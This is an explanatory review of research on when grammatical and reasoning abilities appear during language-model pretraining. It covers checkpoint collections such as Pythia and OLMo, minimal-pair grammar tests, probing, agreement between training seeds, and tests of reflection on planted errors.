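# How language and reasoning abilities emerge during pretraining, and what behavioural tests cannot show about it

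## What it means for an ability to appear during pretraining

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Before training, the weights are random and the output is noise. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict ordinary text. By the end, it can usually produce grammatical sentences, copy patterns, do some arithmetic and draw simple inferences. These abilities emerge during training without anyone programming them in. Researchers who save copies of the model during training can study when each ability appeared and what changed inside the model around that time.

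Most research on language models examines only the trained model. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a trained model is a snapshot of a process, and that describing its final weights does not explain why training produced them. Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, an interview with the researcher Naomi Saphra, gives an example from image recognition. Some networks contain neurons that respond strongly to only one class of picture, such as cats. Performance improved when researchers intervened during training to stop these neurons from forming, even though they look essential.

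### Learning to predict text

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models learn by next-token prediction: from the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the continuation. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, uses the sentence "I like my coffee with cream and ___". If the text continues with "sugar", a good model will have given "sugar" a high probability. The loss measures how far the model fell short. For a single token it is

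loss = −log p(actual next token | preceding tokens)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. In each training step, the training program averages the loss over a new batch of text and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average.

The average loss tends to fall during training, but it is a poor guide to when a particular ability appears. Trott points out that a model might learn parts of speech, basic constructions and word meanings together or one after another, and a loss averaged over thousands of contexts would not distinguish the two cases. Finding out when an ability appears therefore requires a test designed for that ability.

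BERT, an older model that still appears in much of this research, was trained by masked-word prediction instead. The training program hides some of the tokens in a passage, and the model predicts them from the words on both sides. A next-token model has to predict a verb from only the words before it.

Pretraining is only one stage of training. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) report that it took 90% or more of the computation used for their base models, mostly on web text. A shorter stage called mid-training followed, with selected documents and synthetic exercises meant to improve the models' weak mathematics. A jump in mathematics scores during mid-training may be due to the new data rather than to more training on the earlier kind, so it matters which stage a checkpoint comes from.

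### Inside a transformer

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. These intermediate numbers are called activations, and they change with each sentence the model processes, while its weights stay fixed. Within each layer, components called attention heads move information between positions in the text, and other components then revise the list at each position separately. A next-token model computes the probabilities for the next token from the last layer's list at the final position.

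The smallest model in the original Pythia collection, described below, has 6 layers with 8 attention heads each and represents each token by 512 numbers. The largest has 36 layers with 40 heads each and uses 5,120 numbers per token. Attention heads are the parts of the model that can carry information from one token to another. After "The keys on the cabinet", for example, the model predicts the next word at "cabinet", but the choice between "is" and "are" depends on "keys", three words earlier, so attention heads have to carry forward the information that "keys" is plural.

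### Checkpoints, seeds and who publishes them

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment of training. Developers save checkpoints partly so that they can resume training after a crash. Research on emergence relies on them, because anyone who has them can run today's tests on the model as it was after one step or a hundred thousand.

The research group EleutherAI built its Pythia collection of models for this purpose. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (weights), on the same text in the same order. They then trained each size again on a version of the text without near-duplicates. Every model has 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every thousand steps. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so the evenly spaced checkpoints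 are about 2.1 billion tokens apart. At any given step, small and large models trained on the same version have seen identical text, so differences in training text can't explain differences between them.

Two training runs with the same settings still differ if they use different seeds, the random choices that fix the starting weights and, in most designs, the order of the data. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) warn that a finding about one trained model may not hold for the procedure that produced it. They released 25 versions of BERT with different seeds so that others could check. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) did the same for next-token models, adding nine seeds at each of five small Pythia sizes, with about 7,000 new checkpoints. Training was mostly consistent across seeds, but at 410 million parameters, two of the ten runs had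 sudden spikes in loss and ended with outlying accuracy. A researcher who had only one of those two runs could not have known it was unusual.

Other collections include larger models but have fewer seeds and more widely spaced checkpoints. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model of 46 natural and 13 programming languages (*BLOOM*, 2022), has few intermediate checkpoints. *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (Wang, Minervini and Ponti, 2024) examined three of the smaller BLOOM models and found that some files labelled with different steps held the same weights. Discarding the duplicates left six, eight and four checkpoints for the three models. Two of the models showed a severe drop at a single checkpoint, and the researchers could not rule out a saving error, which is easy to mistake for forgetting when there are so few checkpoints.

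The LLM360 project and the Allen Institute for AI, which makes the OLMo models, have since published denser records of much longer training runs. *LLM360* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) released two models of about 7 billion parameters with their data, code and checkpoints, and *LLM360 K2* (2025) extended the project to 65 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released every intermediate checkpoint of its models.

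| Collection | Model sizes (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Public checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | about 300 billion | 154 per model |
| PolyPythias | 14 to 410 million, ten seeds each | about 300 billion | 154 per run |
| MultiBERTs | one size, 25 seeds | 2 million steps | 28 for each of five runs |
| BLOOM | 560 million to 176 billion | about 341 billion for the smaller models | 4 to 8 usable for three smaller models |
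| LLM360 Amber | 7 billion | 1.3 trillion | 360 |
| LLM360 CrystalCoder | 7 billion | 1.4 trillion | 143 |
| OLMo 2 | 7, 13 and 32 billion | 4 to 6.6 trillion | thousands across the family |
| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | up to 5.9 trillion in pretraining | all |

Researchers can date the appearance of an ability no more precisely than the gap between two checkpoints. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 has a checkpoint roughly every 4 billion tokens, while Apertus 8B, another open model, has one roughly every 210 billion. Two thirds of a Pythia training run would fit before the first Apertus checkpoint after the start. If an ability forms in Apertus before that checkpoint, researchers can say only that it formed early.

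Leading laboratories do not publish such checkpoints. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that even companies that allow some access to a model's internals rarely share intermediate checkpoints, and that access to more than one training run of a large model is rarer still. Downloadable weights usually come only from the end of training, and outsiders cannot easily recreate the earlier stages. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 model releases, and none of the 27 that offered weights without fuller openness met its criteria for training code or replicable data. Training is also expensive. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the computing time for their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model would cost $2.75 million.

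The evidence on emergence therefore comes almost entirely from open models of modest size. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) is a typical example. It required public checkpoints at reasonably close spacing, and used models from Pythia, OLMo and LLM360 with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Outsiders cannot check whether abilities appear at the same points in training in the strongest commercial models.

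### Emergence over training and emergence with size

"Emergence" has another common meaning in this literature. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Each point in their graphs is a separate model that has finished training. For example, on one set of arithmetic problems, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters score close to zero, while the 13-billion-parameter version does much better. This shows that the ability appears between two model sizes, but not when during its training the 13-billion-parameter model began to add correctly, or whether it did so suddenly.

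Emergence over training is the appearance of an ability during one model's training run, where each point on a graph is a checkpoint from that run. It is easy to confuse with emergence over scale, which compares different models, because many graphs have training computation on the horizontal axis. Computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a bigger model and a longer run both move a point to the right.

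Some changes depend on both model size and training time. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues looked at whether the Pythia models score better on questions whose terms occur often in the training text. The link appeared in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, but only after 65,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and was largely absent from smaller models.

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes one attempt to connect the two meanings. On this account, loss predicts ability better than parameter count does, and performance on a hard task stays at chance until the loss falls far enough. A small model that never reaches that loss would never show the ability, while a large one would show it partway through training.

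### Correct answers, decodability and use

The earlier example, "The keys on the cabinet", needs the verb "are" because its subject, "keys", is plural, but the nearer noun, "cabinet", is singular and can lead a model to choose "is". A researcher can ask whether the model chooses the correct verb, whether the subject's number can be read from its activations, and whether the model uses that information to choose.

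We can judge whether a model is correct from its output alone. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) take the probability the model gives to verbs that agree with the subject and subtract the probability it gives to verbs that don't. If "are" gets 0.12 and "is" gets 0.05 after "The keys on the cabinet", the difference is 0.07 in favour of the right answer, even if the model gives some other word a higher probability than either. They pair this phrase with "The key on the cabinet", where "is" should get the higher probability, so a model that favours "are" everywhere will fail on the second.

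To test decodability, a researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's activations whether a subject is singular or plural. In "the keys to the cabinet", the task is nearly trivial with the activations at "keys", because the word itself is plural. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) found that in every layer of BERT, the activations of a noun or an unmasked verb remove nearly all uncertainty about its number. Success with the activations at "cabinet" is more informative, because the model must have transferred information about the number of "keys" to that position.

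Even then, the model may not use the information, because, as Kendiukhov stresses, a successful probe shows only that a property is present in the activations. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers remove it from the activations and check whether the answer changes. Lasri and colleagues did this and found that BERT got worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. They also found that BERT keeps the grammatical number of nouns and of verbs in separate parts of its activations, so finding number in one place does not show which copy BERT uses to choose the verb.

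Lasri and colleagues point out that a model cannot use information that its activations lack, so decodability is necessary for use but not sufficient. Information should therefore become decodable no later than the model starts using it. Measurements can still show the reverse order if the probe is too simple to find information the model already uses. Correct answers are less closely tied to either decodability or use, because a model can get the right verb in more than one way.

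Suppose a researcher tests a hypothetical model on many sentences like the example. Each test offers two verb forms, so guessing gives 50%. The last column shows the score after the researcher removes the part of the activations that the probe uses to identify the subject's number.

| Tokens read | Correct answers | Probe accuracy at the last noun | Correct answers with number removed |
|---|---|---|---|
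| 0.5 billion | 50% | 54% | 50% |
| 1 billion | 51% | 88% | 51% |
| 3 billion | 84% | 95% | 82% |
| 8 billion | 93% | 97% | 55% |
| 100 billion | 96% | 97% | 54% |

Emergence time means the first checkpoint at which a chosen measure crosses a chosen threshold. Suppose the threshold is 80% for the score and the probe, and a 20-point loss for the removal. Decodability then emerges at 1 billion tokens, correct answers at 3 billion and use at 8 billion. At 1 billion tokens, the grammatical number of "keys" is decodable at the position where the model predicts the verb, but its answers are still at chance. At 3 billion, it does well because it has learned that "are" tends to appear soon after the particular word "keys", and enough of the test's nouns are common for such associations to work. By 8 billion, it relies on grammatical number itself. Someone with only the test scores would report that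 the ability emerged at 3 billion tokens, and would see a nine-point gain over the period when the model's method changed.

A model could also use number before it answers correctly. In another invented model, the plural "keys" might already raise the probability of "are" at 2 billion tokens, while "cabinet" raises the probability of "is" by more. The model would still answer "is". Removing the information that "keys" is plural would make the model more confident in that wrong answer without changing its score.

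## When grammar appears in test scores

Most of the evidence about when language models learn grammar comes from test scores at successive checkpoints. The usual test is BLiMP (Warstadt et al., 2019), a collection of English sentence pairs.

### Scoring a minimal pair

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical point, and only one of them is acceptable. For example, "The keys on the cabinet are old" and "The keys on the cabinet is old" differ in subject-verb agreement. BLiMP contains 67 types of pair, called paradigms, with 1,000 pairs each. The paradigms cover 12 broader phenomena, including subject-verb agreement.

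Nobody asks the model which sentence is correct. Instead, the test program computes the probability that the model gives to each whole sentence, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Sentence | "The keys on the cabinet" | Verb | "old" | Full stop | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| with "are" | 10⁻¹² | 0.12 | 0.003 | 0.5 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
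| with "is" | 10⁻¹² | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

Both products are tiny, as they are for almost any sentence, but the first is 3.6 times the second, so the model passes. Part of the margin comes from "old", to which the model assigns a higher probability after "are" than after "is".

The BLiMP score is the percentage of pairs passed, and guessing gives 50%. It ignores how far apart the two probabilities in a pair are. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) keeps that information by dividing each probability by the sum of the two. The acceptable sentence above gets a share of 1.8 / (1.8 + 0.5), or 0.78. Shares of 0.51 and 0.99 both count as one pass, so a model's shares for acceptable sentences can rise a lot while its score stays flat.

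### From word frequencies to longer sequences

Early in training, a language model's predictions resemble those of much simpler statistical models. A unigram model ignores context and assigns each word a probability equal to its frequency in the training text. A bigram model uses only the previous word, and a 5-gram model uses the previous four.

Chang and Bergen, in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021), compared unigram and bigram models with four kinds of neural network, including BERT and the next-token model GPT-2. At each checkpoint they measured the average distance between the two sets of predictions with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical:

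KL = Σ P_simple(w) × log₂ [P_simple(w) / P_network(w)], summed over all words w

All four networks moved towards the unigram model and then away from it. They kept approaching the bigram model for a while longer before moving away from that too. This later approach is evidence of a separate bigram stage. The earlier approach is not, because unigram and bigram predictions overlap, so a network that learns only word frequencies also gets closer to a bigram model.

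Word frequency influenced the predictions so strongly that those for "lollipop" shifted towards its frequency even though this made them worse at first. "Lollipop" is so rare that, where it does occur, a prediction based on its frequency is worse than one that gives every word in the vocabulary an equal chance. The predictions for "lollipop" later improved.

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, extended the comparison to longer sequences. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model five times with different seeds, and computed the surprisal, −log₂ P, of a million tokens at each of 222 checkpoints. They correlated these with surprisals from n-gram models. The correlation with the unigram model peaked at about step 1,000, or 33 million tokens. The correlations with the 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models peaked later, in that order.

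After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens these models generated were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of the completions contained the phrase "of the first". By step 10,000 the models usually wrote coherent sentences, such as "This is a great way to make a difference in your life."

These early studies used small models and few designs. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) confirmed the sequence in 1,418 model instances with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. These included two alternatives to the transformer, Mamba and RWKV, though only in small versions with short training runs. The test words came from sentences that none of the models had seen in training.

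Because the n-gram models overlap, Michaelov and colleagues also fitted a regression at each checkpoint, which estimates the contribution of each factor while holding the others constant:

log P_network(w) ≈ a + b₁ log P_unigram(w) + b₂ log P_5-gram(w) + b₃ similarity(w, context)

The last term measures how close the word's meaning is to the average meaning of the words before it. In the first phase, the weight on word frequency (b₁) rises sharply. In the second, it falls while the weight on 5-grams (b₂) rises, and in the third, the weights settle. At the peak of the frequency phase, the three factors explain 86% to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions. The share then drops, most in the largest models, but never below half. Those models are also the ones that do better on standard benchmarks in this period, which suggests that they have begun to use information beyond the three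 factors.

The order of the stages varies much less between models than their timing. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) reports that the Pythia models' predictions match bigrams and trigrams most closely around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Fehlauer and colleagues found that Pythia's predictions are closest to plain word frequencies around step 256, or 540 million tokens. Chang and colleagues' GPT-2 models reached that point after four times as many steps but only a sixteenth of the tokens, because each step covered far less text. The timing of a stage in one training set-up therefore doesn't carry over to another, whether it is measured in steps or tokens.

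The stages limit what grammar a model could have learned at each point. A bigram model can give "these books" a higher probability than "these book", because the two words are adjacent. It can't use "keys" to predict "are" in "The keys on the cabinet are old". A 5-gram model could, since "keys on the cabinet are" is five words long, but only if that sequence occurred in its training text. If the phrase is "the old cabinet", "keys" is too far from "are" for the 5-gram model to use.

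### How early the scores rise

Grammar scores rise soon after these stages. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, tested checkpoints of OLMo 2 on a tenth of BLiMP. The 7-billion-parameter model passed 80% within 25 billion tokens, roughly 0.6% of the run's total of about 4 trillion, and its score then stayed stable to the end of pretraining. The paper also gives a figure of 0.05%, but that looks like a slip, because it describes 12.5% of the data as 25 times longer, which implies 0.5%.

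*Fifty shapes of BLiMP* (Bunzeck and Zarrieß, 2024) had earlier found a similar pattern in Pythia, whose 1.4-billion-parameter model made most of its gains in the first 4% to 5% of training. Pythia's training text has only 300 billion tokens, so this is 12 to 15 billion tokens. That is a much larger percentage of training than in OLMo 2, but the amount of text is of the same order.

Scores on a single grammatical phenomenon can start to rise even earlier. Van der Wal and colleagues tested the PolyPythias models on gender agreement, as in "Ann hurt herself" rather than "Ann hurt himself". Scores began to rise between steps 100 and 1,000, after 0.2 to 2.1 billion tokens of training, but were still low at step 1,000.

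The final BLiMP scores leave little room for later improvement. Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters all finish at 82%. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (Renduchintala and Bhatia, 2026) reports 84% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Once a model reaches this level, we can infer very little from its average BLiMP score about what it learns afterwards.

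### Which constructions come first, and which never settle

The average also hides large differences between constructions. Studies from 2021 and 2022, which Bunzeck and Zarrieß review, found that models master word forms and short-distance grammar before rules that span more of a sentence. The later rules include island effects, which limit what a question word can refer to. For example, "What did Ann leave after Ben cooked?" is unacceptable, although its meaning is easy to guess.

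*The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (Choshen et al., 2021) showed that models with different seeds, designs and training data acquire grammatical phenomena in a similar order, even when their final scores differ, so the order can't be an accident of one training run. It may still depend on how the model receives its text. *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* (2025) found that in models that read words or pieces of words, scores on vocabulary and on more than half of the BLiMP phenomena rise closely together. The link is much weaker in models that read single characters.

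Bunzeck and Zarrieß looked at the curves for all 67 paradigms separately. They used six Pythia models and four very small models of their own, with 3 to 11 million parameters, and sorted the curves by shape:

| Shape of the curve | Pythia | Small models |
|---|---|---|
| Fast early rise, then level | 46% | 33% |
| Level throughout | 15% | 15% |
| Flat, then a sudden rise, then level | 13% | 12% |
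| A dip, then recovery | 4% | 12% |
| Lasting decline, or no stable level | 22% | 27% |

The researchers assigned the shapes by eye, with the help of fitted curves, so the exact percentages are approximate. But the irregular curves are too common to dismiss. In some phenomena, one paradigm improved while a related one got worse by almost the same amount, so their average barely changed. Sudden rises were concentrated in small models. Nearly half the curves of the 14-million-parameter Pythia had one, and the models with 160 million parameters or more had none. A jump in a grammar score may therefore depend as much on the size of the model, or the spacing of its checkpoints, as on the construction.

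Children can show a similar dip and recovery, saying "went", then "goed", then "went" again. *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* (2024) describes the usual explanation, which researchers have also applied to language models: the learner applies the regular "-ed" ending too widely before mastering the exceptions. This fits irregular verbs but doesn't explain the paradigms whose scores fall and never recover.

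Renduchintala and Bhatia found that some of these failures persist in much larger models. One paradigm contrasts "It is herself that Ann criticised" with "It is herself that criticised Ann". Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters passes just under 50% of such pairs, no better than guessing. In a GPT-2 model, the score on this paradigm rose early in training and then fell.

Researchers suspected that the lowest-scoring constructions were too rare in web text. For each of the nine paradigms with the lowest scores, they trained GPT-2 on 100 million tokens, with 1% of the text replaced by synthetic documents containing about 3,000 examples of the construction. Scores improved on eight of the nine. The score on the "herself" paradigm rose from 37% to 79%, and as few as 30 examples were enough to raise it to 72%. Synthetic text without the target construction had much smaller effects. So when a construction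 emerges late or not at all, the cause may be the training text rather than the difficulty of the rule. However, the added sentences followed the same templates as the test, so the model may have learned the template without learning the rule.

### Agreement between training runs

Most published curves come from one run per model, but a second run would usually give very similar grammar scores. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on 34 phenomena under 96 configurations. The researchers converted accuracy to a scale from 0 to 1 and took the gap between the best and worst seed. The median gap was 0.02 and the mean was 0.06, or about one and three percentage points where accuracy is well above chance. The scale compresses differences near and below 50% accuracy, so it would hide some disagreement on the hardest constructions.

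Among the fifty PolyPythias runs, the two with spikes in loss were the only outliers in final accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues called a run an outlier if its final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for its size, on four tests where all the models scored above chance. Both outliers belong to the largest size in the collection, so we can't tell from this collection whether such runs become more common in bigger models.

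Runs with similar scores can still give different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds on multiple-choice science questions with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, when accuracy was only starting to improve. It fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If two runs would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on about 63%. The researchers suggest that the early peak comes from all the runs starting with the same wrong default answers.

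Fehlauer and colleagues compared the full probabilities instead of the answers. They took five seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and computed the average KL divergence between seeds for the next token. The similarity between runs went through four phases:

| Training steps | Tokens read | Similarity between seeds | Predictions at this time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | up to 34 million | hardly changes | nearly equal for all words |
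| 16 to 256 | 34 to 540 million | rises sharply | approach word frequencies |
| 256 to 2,000 | 0.5 to 4.2 billion | falls sharply | begin to depend on context |
| from 2,000 | from 4.2 billion | rises slowly in larger models | make more use of distant context |

The loss fell throughout, so between steps 256 and 2,000 every run was getting better at predicting text while the runs were growing less alike. Models seem to be able to start using context in several ways, although they can match word frequencies in only one. Chang and colleagues had already found that the correlations between their five GPT-2 runs peaked, dipped and recovered. Fehlauer and colleagues found that recovery depends on model size, since their smallest models ended about as far apart as they began. Recovery also depends on the kind of word. Runs came to agree on common words and function words such as "the" and "of",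 but they finished further apart on rare words than they started. Pythia's learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, was still increasing during the early phases and may have affected their timing.

The same broad pattern appeared on BLiMP when the researchers compared the share of probability that different seeds gave to the acceptable sentence. Suppose one run gives it 0.78 and another 0.55. Both pass the pair and get the same score, but the KL divergence between them is about 0.12 nats. Stable scores across seeds show that the level of performance is repeatable, but not that the runs have learned the same thing.

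### What a correct choice can rest on

A model may pass a grammar test without using any grammar. In one BLiMP paradigm, the acceptable sentence always has a pronoun such as "her" where the unacceptable one has "herself". Bunzeck and Zarrieß note that "her" is about 27 times as common as "herself" in a large collection of web text. A model that used only word frequencies would tend to pass these pairs, and scores on this paradigm are almost perfect from the earliest checkpoints. Vazquez Martinez and colleagues, in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023), found several weaknesses in BLiMP and a related test, and argued that researchers should combine such scores with other tests and with measurements of the model's internal state.

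A model may also answer correctly because it has memorised phrases. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, looked for this effect in the first 2,000 training steps of small models with 35 to 130 million parameters. From each BLiMP sentence, they extracted the shortest stretch of words that contains the grammatical contrast and the context needed to judge it. They searched the training text for exact matches and separated the pairs with a match for either sentence from those with none.

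In five grammatical phenomena, the pairs with a match reached 80% accuracy before the pairs without one. The delay was short for regular subject-verb agreement and longer for irregular past participles. To check that the group sizes hadn't caused the delay, the researchers divided the same pairs at random 1,000 times for each phenomenon and seed. In at least two of the three runs of the main model, these random divisions rarely produced a delay as long as the real one. A sixth phenomenon, a form of agreement between determiners and nouns, showed no delay. Most of BLiMP was unsuitable for the comparison, often because the models learned a paradigm too quickly or never reached 80%.

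The result fits a model that learns particular phrases first and later extends the pattern to new ones, but there are other possible explanations. Phrases that occur in the training text probably also contain more common words, and the random divisions don't control for that. A pair with no exact match in the training text may still resemble many sentences in it. The experiment does establish that a BLiMP curve can combine an early emergence time for familiar phrases with a later one for unfamiliar phrases, and that when the overall score crosses 80% depends partly on how many of each the test contains.

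## When reasoning appears in test scores

In BLiMP, a model chooses between two sentences, while tests of reasoning usually require an answer that takes several steps or follows from a passage. But researchers who study pretraining use the word "reasoning" broadly. Their easiest tasks chain two string operations, such as turning "run" into "running" and then putting it in capitals. The hardest include word problems like those in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics questions. The strongest models of 2026 prove conjectures that had been open for decades, so these tests cover only the most elementary part of what language models can now do.

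### A similar order in different models

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* covers the widest range of tasks. It proposes that models have an "implicit curriculum", learning skills in a stable order that follows from how the skills build on one another. To test this, it introduces 53 simple tasks and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones together.

| Task | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
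| Copy a string | gTpigTHK | gTpigTHK |
| Give the "-ing" form | run | running |
| Apply a rule | If it rains, the ground gets wet. It rains. Is the ground wet? | yes |
| Calculate in two steps | 3 + 4, then multiply by 2 | 14 |
| Composite: "-ing" form, then capitals | run | RUNNING |
| Composite: French translation, then capitals | hello | BONJOUR |

An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the expected output. A correct answer to the fourth task does not show how the model calculated it. Later sections address that question by examining circuits.

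The researchers took about 20 checkpoints of each of their nine models from the first trillion tokens of training. The paper gives the spacing as roughly 20 billion tokens, but 20 checkpoints spread over a trillion tokens would be about 50 billion apart. Either spacing is too wide to show much about the order of skills that all appear in the first few tens of billions of tokens, when most of the rise in BLiMP scores happens.

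A task counted as having emerged at the first checkpoint where the model got more than 80% of its items right. Copying and simple pronoun questions emerged early in every model. Converting between capitals and lower case followed, then word forms such as plurals, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. Multi-step arithmetic and most of the harder composite tasks emerged last or not at all.

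The researchers compared models using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two models learn the tasks in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The comparison includes a tenth model, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, which brings the number of pairs to 45. The correlation averaged 0.81 across these pairs and was lowest, at 0.64, between the smallest Pythia and the largest OLMo 2. Agreement could also be high between models from different developers, such as LLM360's Amber and the largest Pythia, which had a correlation of 0.90.

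Part of this agreement comes from tasks that the models never learned. The researchers tied these tasks for last place in each model's order, so the orders of two models that fail on the same tasks will correlate somewhat even if the models learn the rest in different orders. The agreement is also much weaker if the threshold is a share of each model's own best score, which the next section examines.

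### Whether parts come before wholes

The hypothesis also predicts that a composite task will not emerge before the simple tasks it combines. This held in 54 of 76 cases. In the other 22 (29%), the composite task emerged before one of its simple tasks (19 cases) or both (three cases). The researchers had planned to count every combination of composite task, simple task and model, which would have given several hundred cases, and the paper does not explain how they arrived at 76.

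A composite task that emerges at the same checkpoint as its parts counts in favour of the prediction. These ties are more common when checkpoints are widely spaced, which makes the prediction easier to confirm.

Some of the violations may come from the tests. All three cases in which the composite task emerged before both of its parts involve giving a first letter. The simple version of that task uses phrases such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composite versions use single words, which may be easier. Some composite tasks also have shortcuts. One asks for the first letter of the Spanish translation of "hello" ("hola"), so a model that ignores the translation and gives the first letter of "hello" is still right. Another asks the model to reverse "Afghanistan" and give the first letter of the result, which is the last letter of the original word. The paper stresses that the dependencies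 describe how the researchers built the tasks and may not match the steps a model takes.

### Predicting one task's curve from the others

The same researchers also looked for the order inside the models. For each task, they collected prompts that the model answered correctly and averaged its activations at the last token, where it begins its answer. The average is a list of numbers known as a task vector or function vector. They took the activations from the full output of one layer in most of the models, and from a few influential attention heads in the largest OLMo 2.

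If tasks with similar vectors have similar learning curves, the vectors should help to predict a curve that nobody has measured. The researchers set aside one composite task at a time and predicted its accuracy at each point in training, t, from the other tasks:

predicted accuracy(t) = w₁ × accuracy₁(t) + w₂ × accuracy₂(t) + …

The weights come from the task vectors alone and stay the same throughout training. The closeness of two vectors is

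K(v, v′) = exp(−‖v − v′‖² / 2σ²)

Closeness is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. Kernel ridge regression, a standard method, turns closeness into weights, w = (K + λI)⁻¹k. K holds the closeness of the other tasks to one another, k holds their closeness to the missing task, and λ is a small number that keeps the weights from becoming extreme.

Across 26 composite tasks, the predicted curves had an average R² between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. The researchers left out tasks whose curves hardly moved, mostly string reversals that the models never learned. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the predicted curve was almost exact for French-to-English translation in capitals, with an R² of 0.99, but the R² was only 0.51 for English to French.

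R² here is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, so it measures how similar their shapes are but not how far apart they are. When the prediction used only simple tasks, the average error grew by 13.5 percentage points, and for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 it tripled from 7 to 21 points. R² fell much less in most models and rose slightly in two. Performance on simple tasks therefore largely predicts when a model improves at a composite task, but not how well it will do. The researchers conclude that combining skills is difficult in itself.

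High R² values are also easier to reach than they seem, because most of the curves rise during training and even a plain average of the other tasks would correlate with the missing one. Since a task vector requires correct answers, the method can reconstruct the history of an ability but cannot predict one that no checkpoint has yet shown.

### Correcting planted errors

The tasks described so far need only a short answer. Language models can also write out intermediate steps before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought. Sometimes they go back and correct a step, which is known as reflection. The Chinese company DeepSeek had attributed reflection to reinforcement learning after pretraining. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) looked for it in 40 checkpoints of OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters.

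The researchers built six test sets from existing questions in mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge. For most sets, they took a correct chain of thought and had a stronger AI model insert small errors, such as an arithmetic mistake, that led to a wrong answer. They then gave the checkpoint the question and the faulty chain, followed by the word "Wait," and let it continue. The checkpoint passed if it still reached the right answer.

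The 7-billion-parameter model showed signs of reflection early in pretraining. After 38 billion tokens, it continued one faulty solution with "Wait, 42.6 is not a whole number." By 198 billion tokens, about 5% of its pretraining, the researchers found reflection in mathematics, code, and verbal and logical reasoning.

Their headline count is less informative. The model corrected at least one faulty chain in 231 of 240 combinations of checkpoint and test set, but one success is very little to require when the GSM8K set alone has 9,070 items. The researchers also classify every correct answer as reflection, at least of an "implicit" kind, even if the model solves the problem afresh without using the faulty chain or simply recalls the answer to a trivia question.

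The trend is better evidence, as accuracy rose with the logarithm of training computation, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.84 across the six sets. These correlations pool models of three sizes, so they mix the effect of longer training with that of larger models. The researchers used another AI model to find explicit reflection, in which the checkpoint writes that something is wrong. People agreed with at least 95% of the cases it flagged, but it missed a quarter to two fifths of the cases they found. The share of problems solved with explicit reflection rose about as steadily as accuracy in all six sets, while the share solved without it showed no trend on the mathematics sets.

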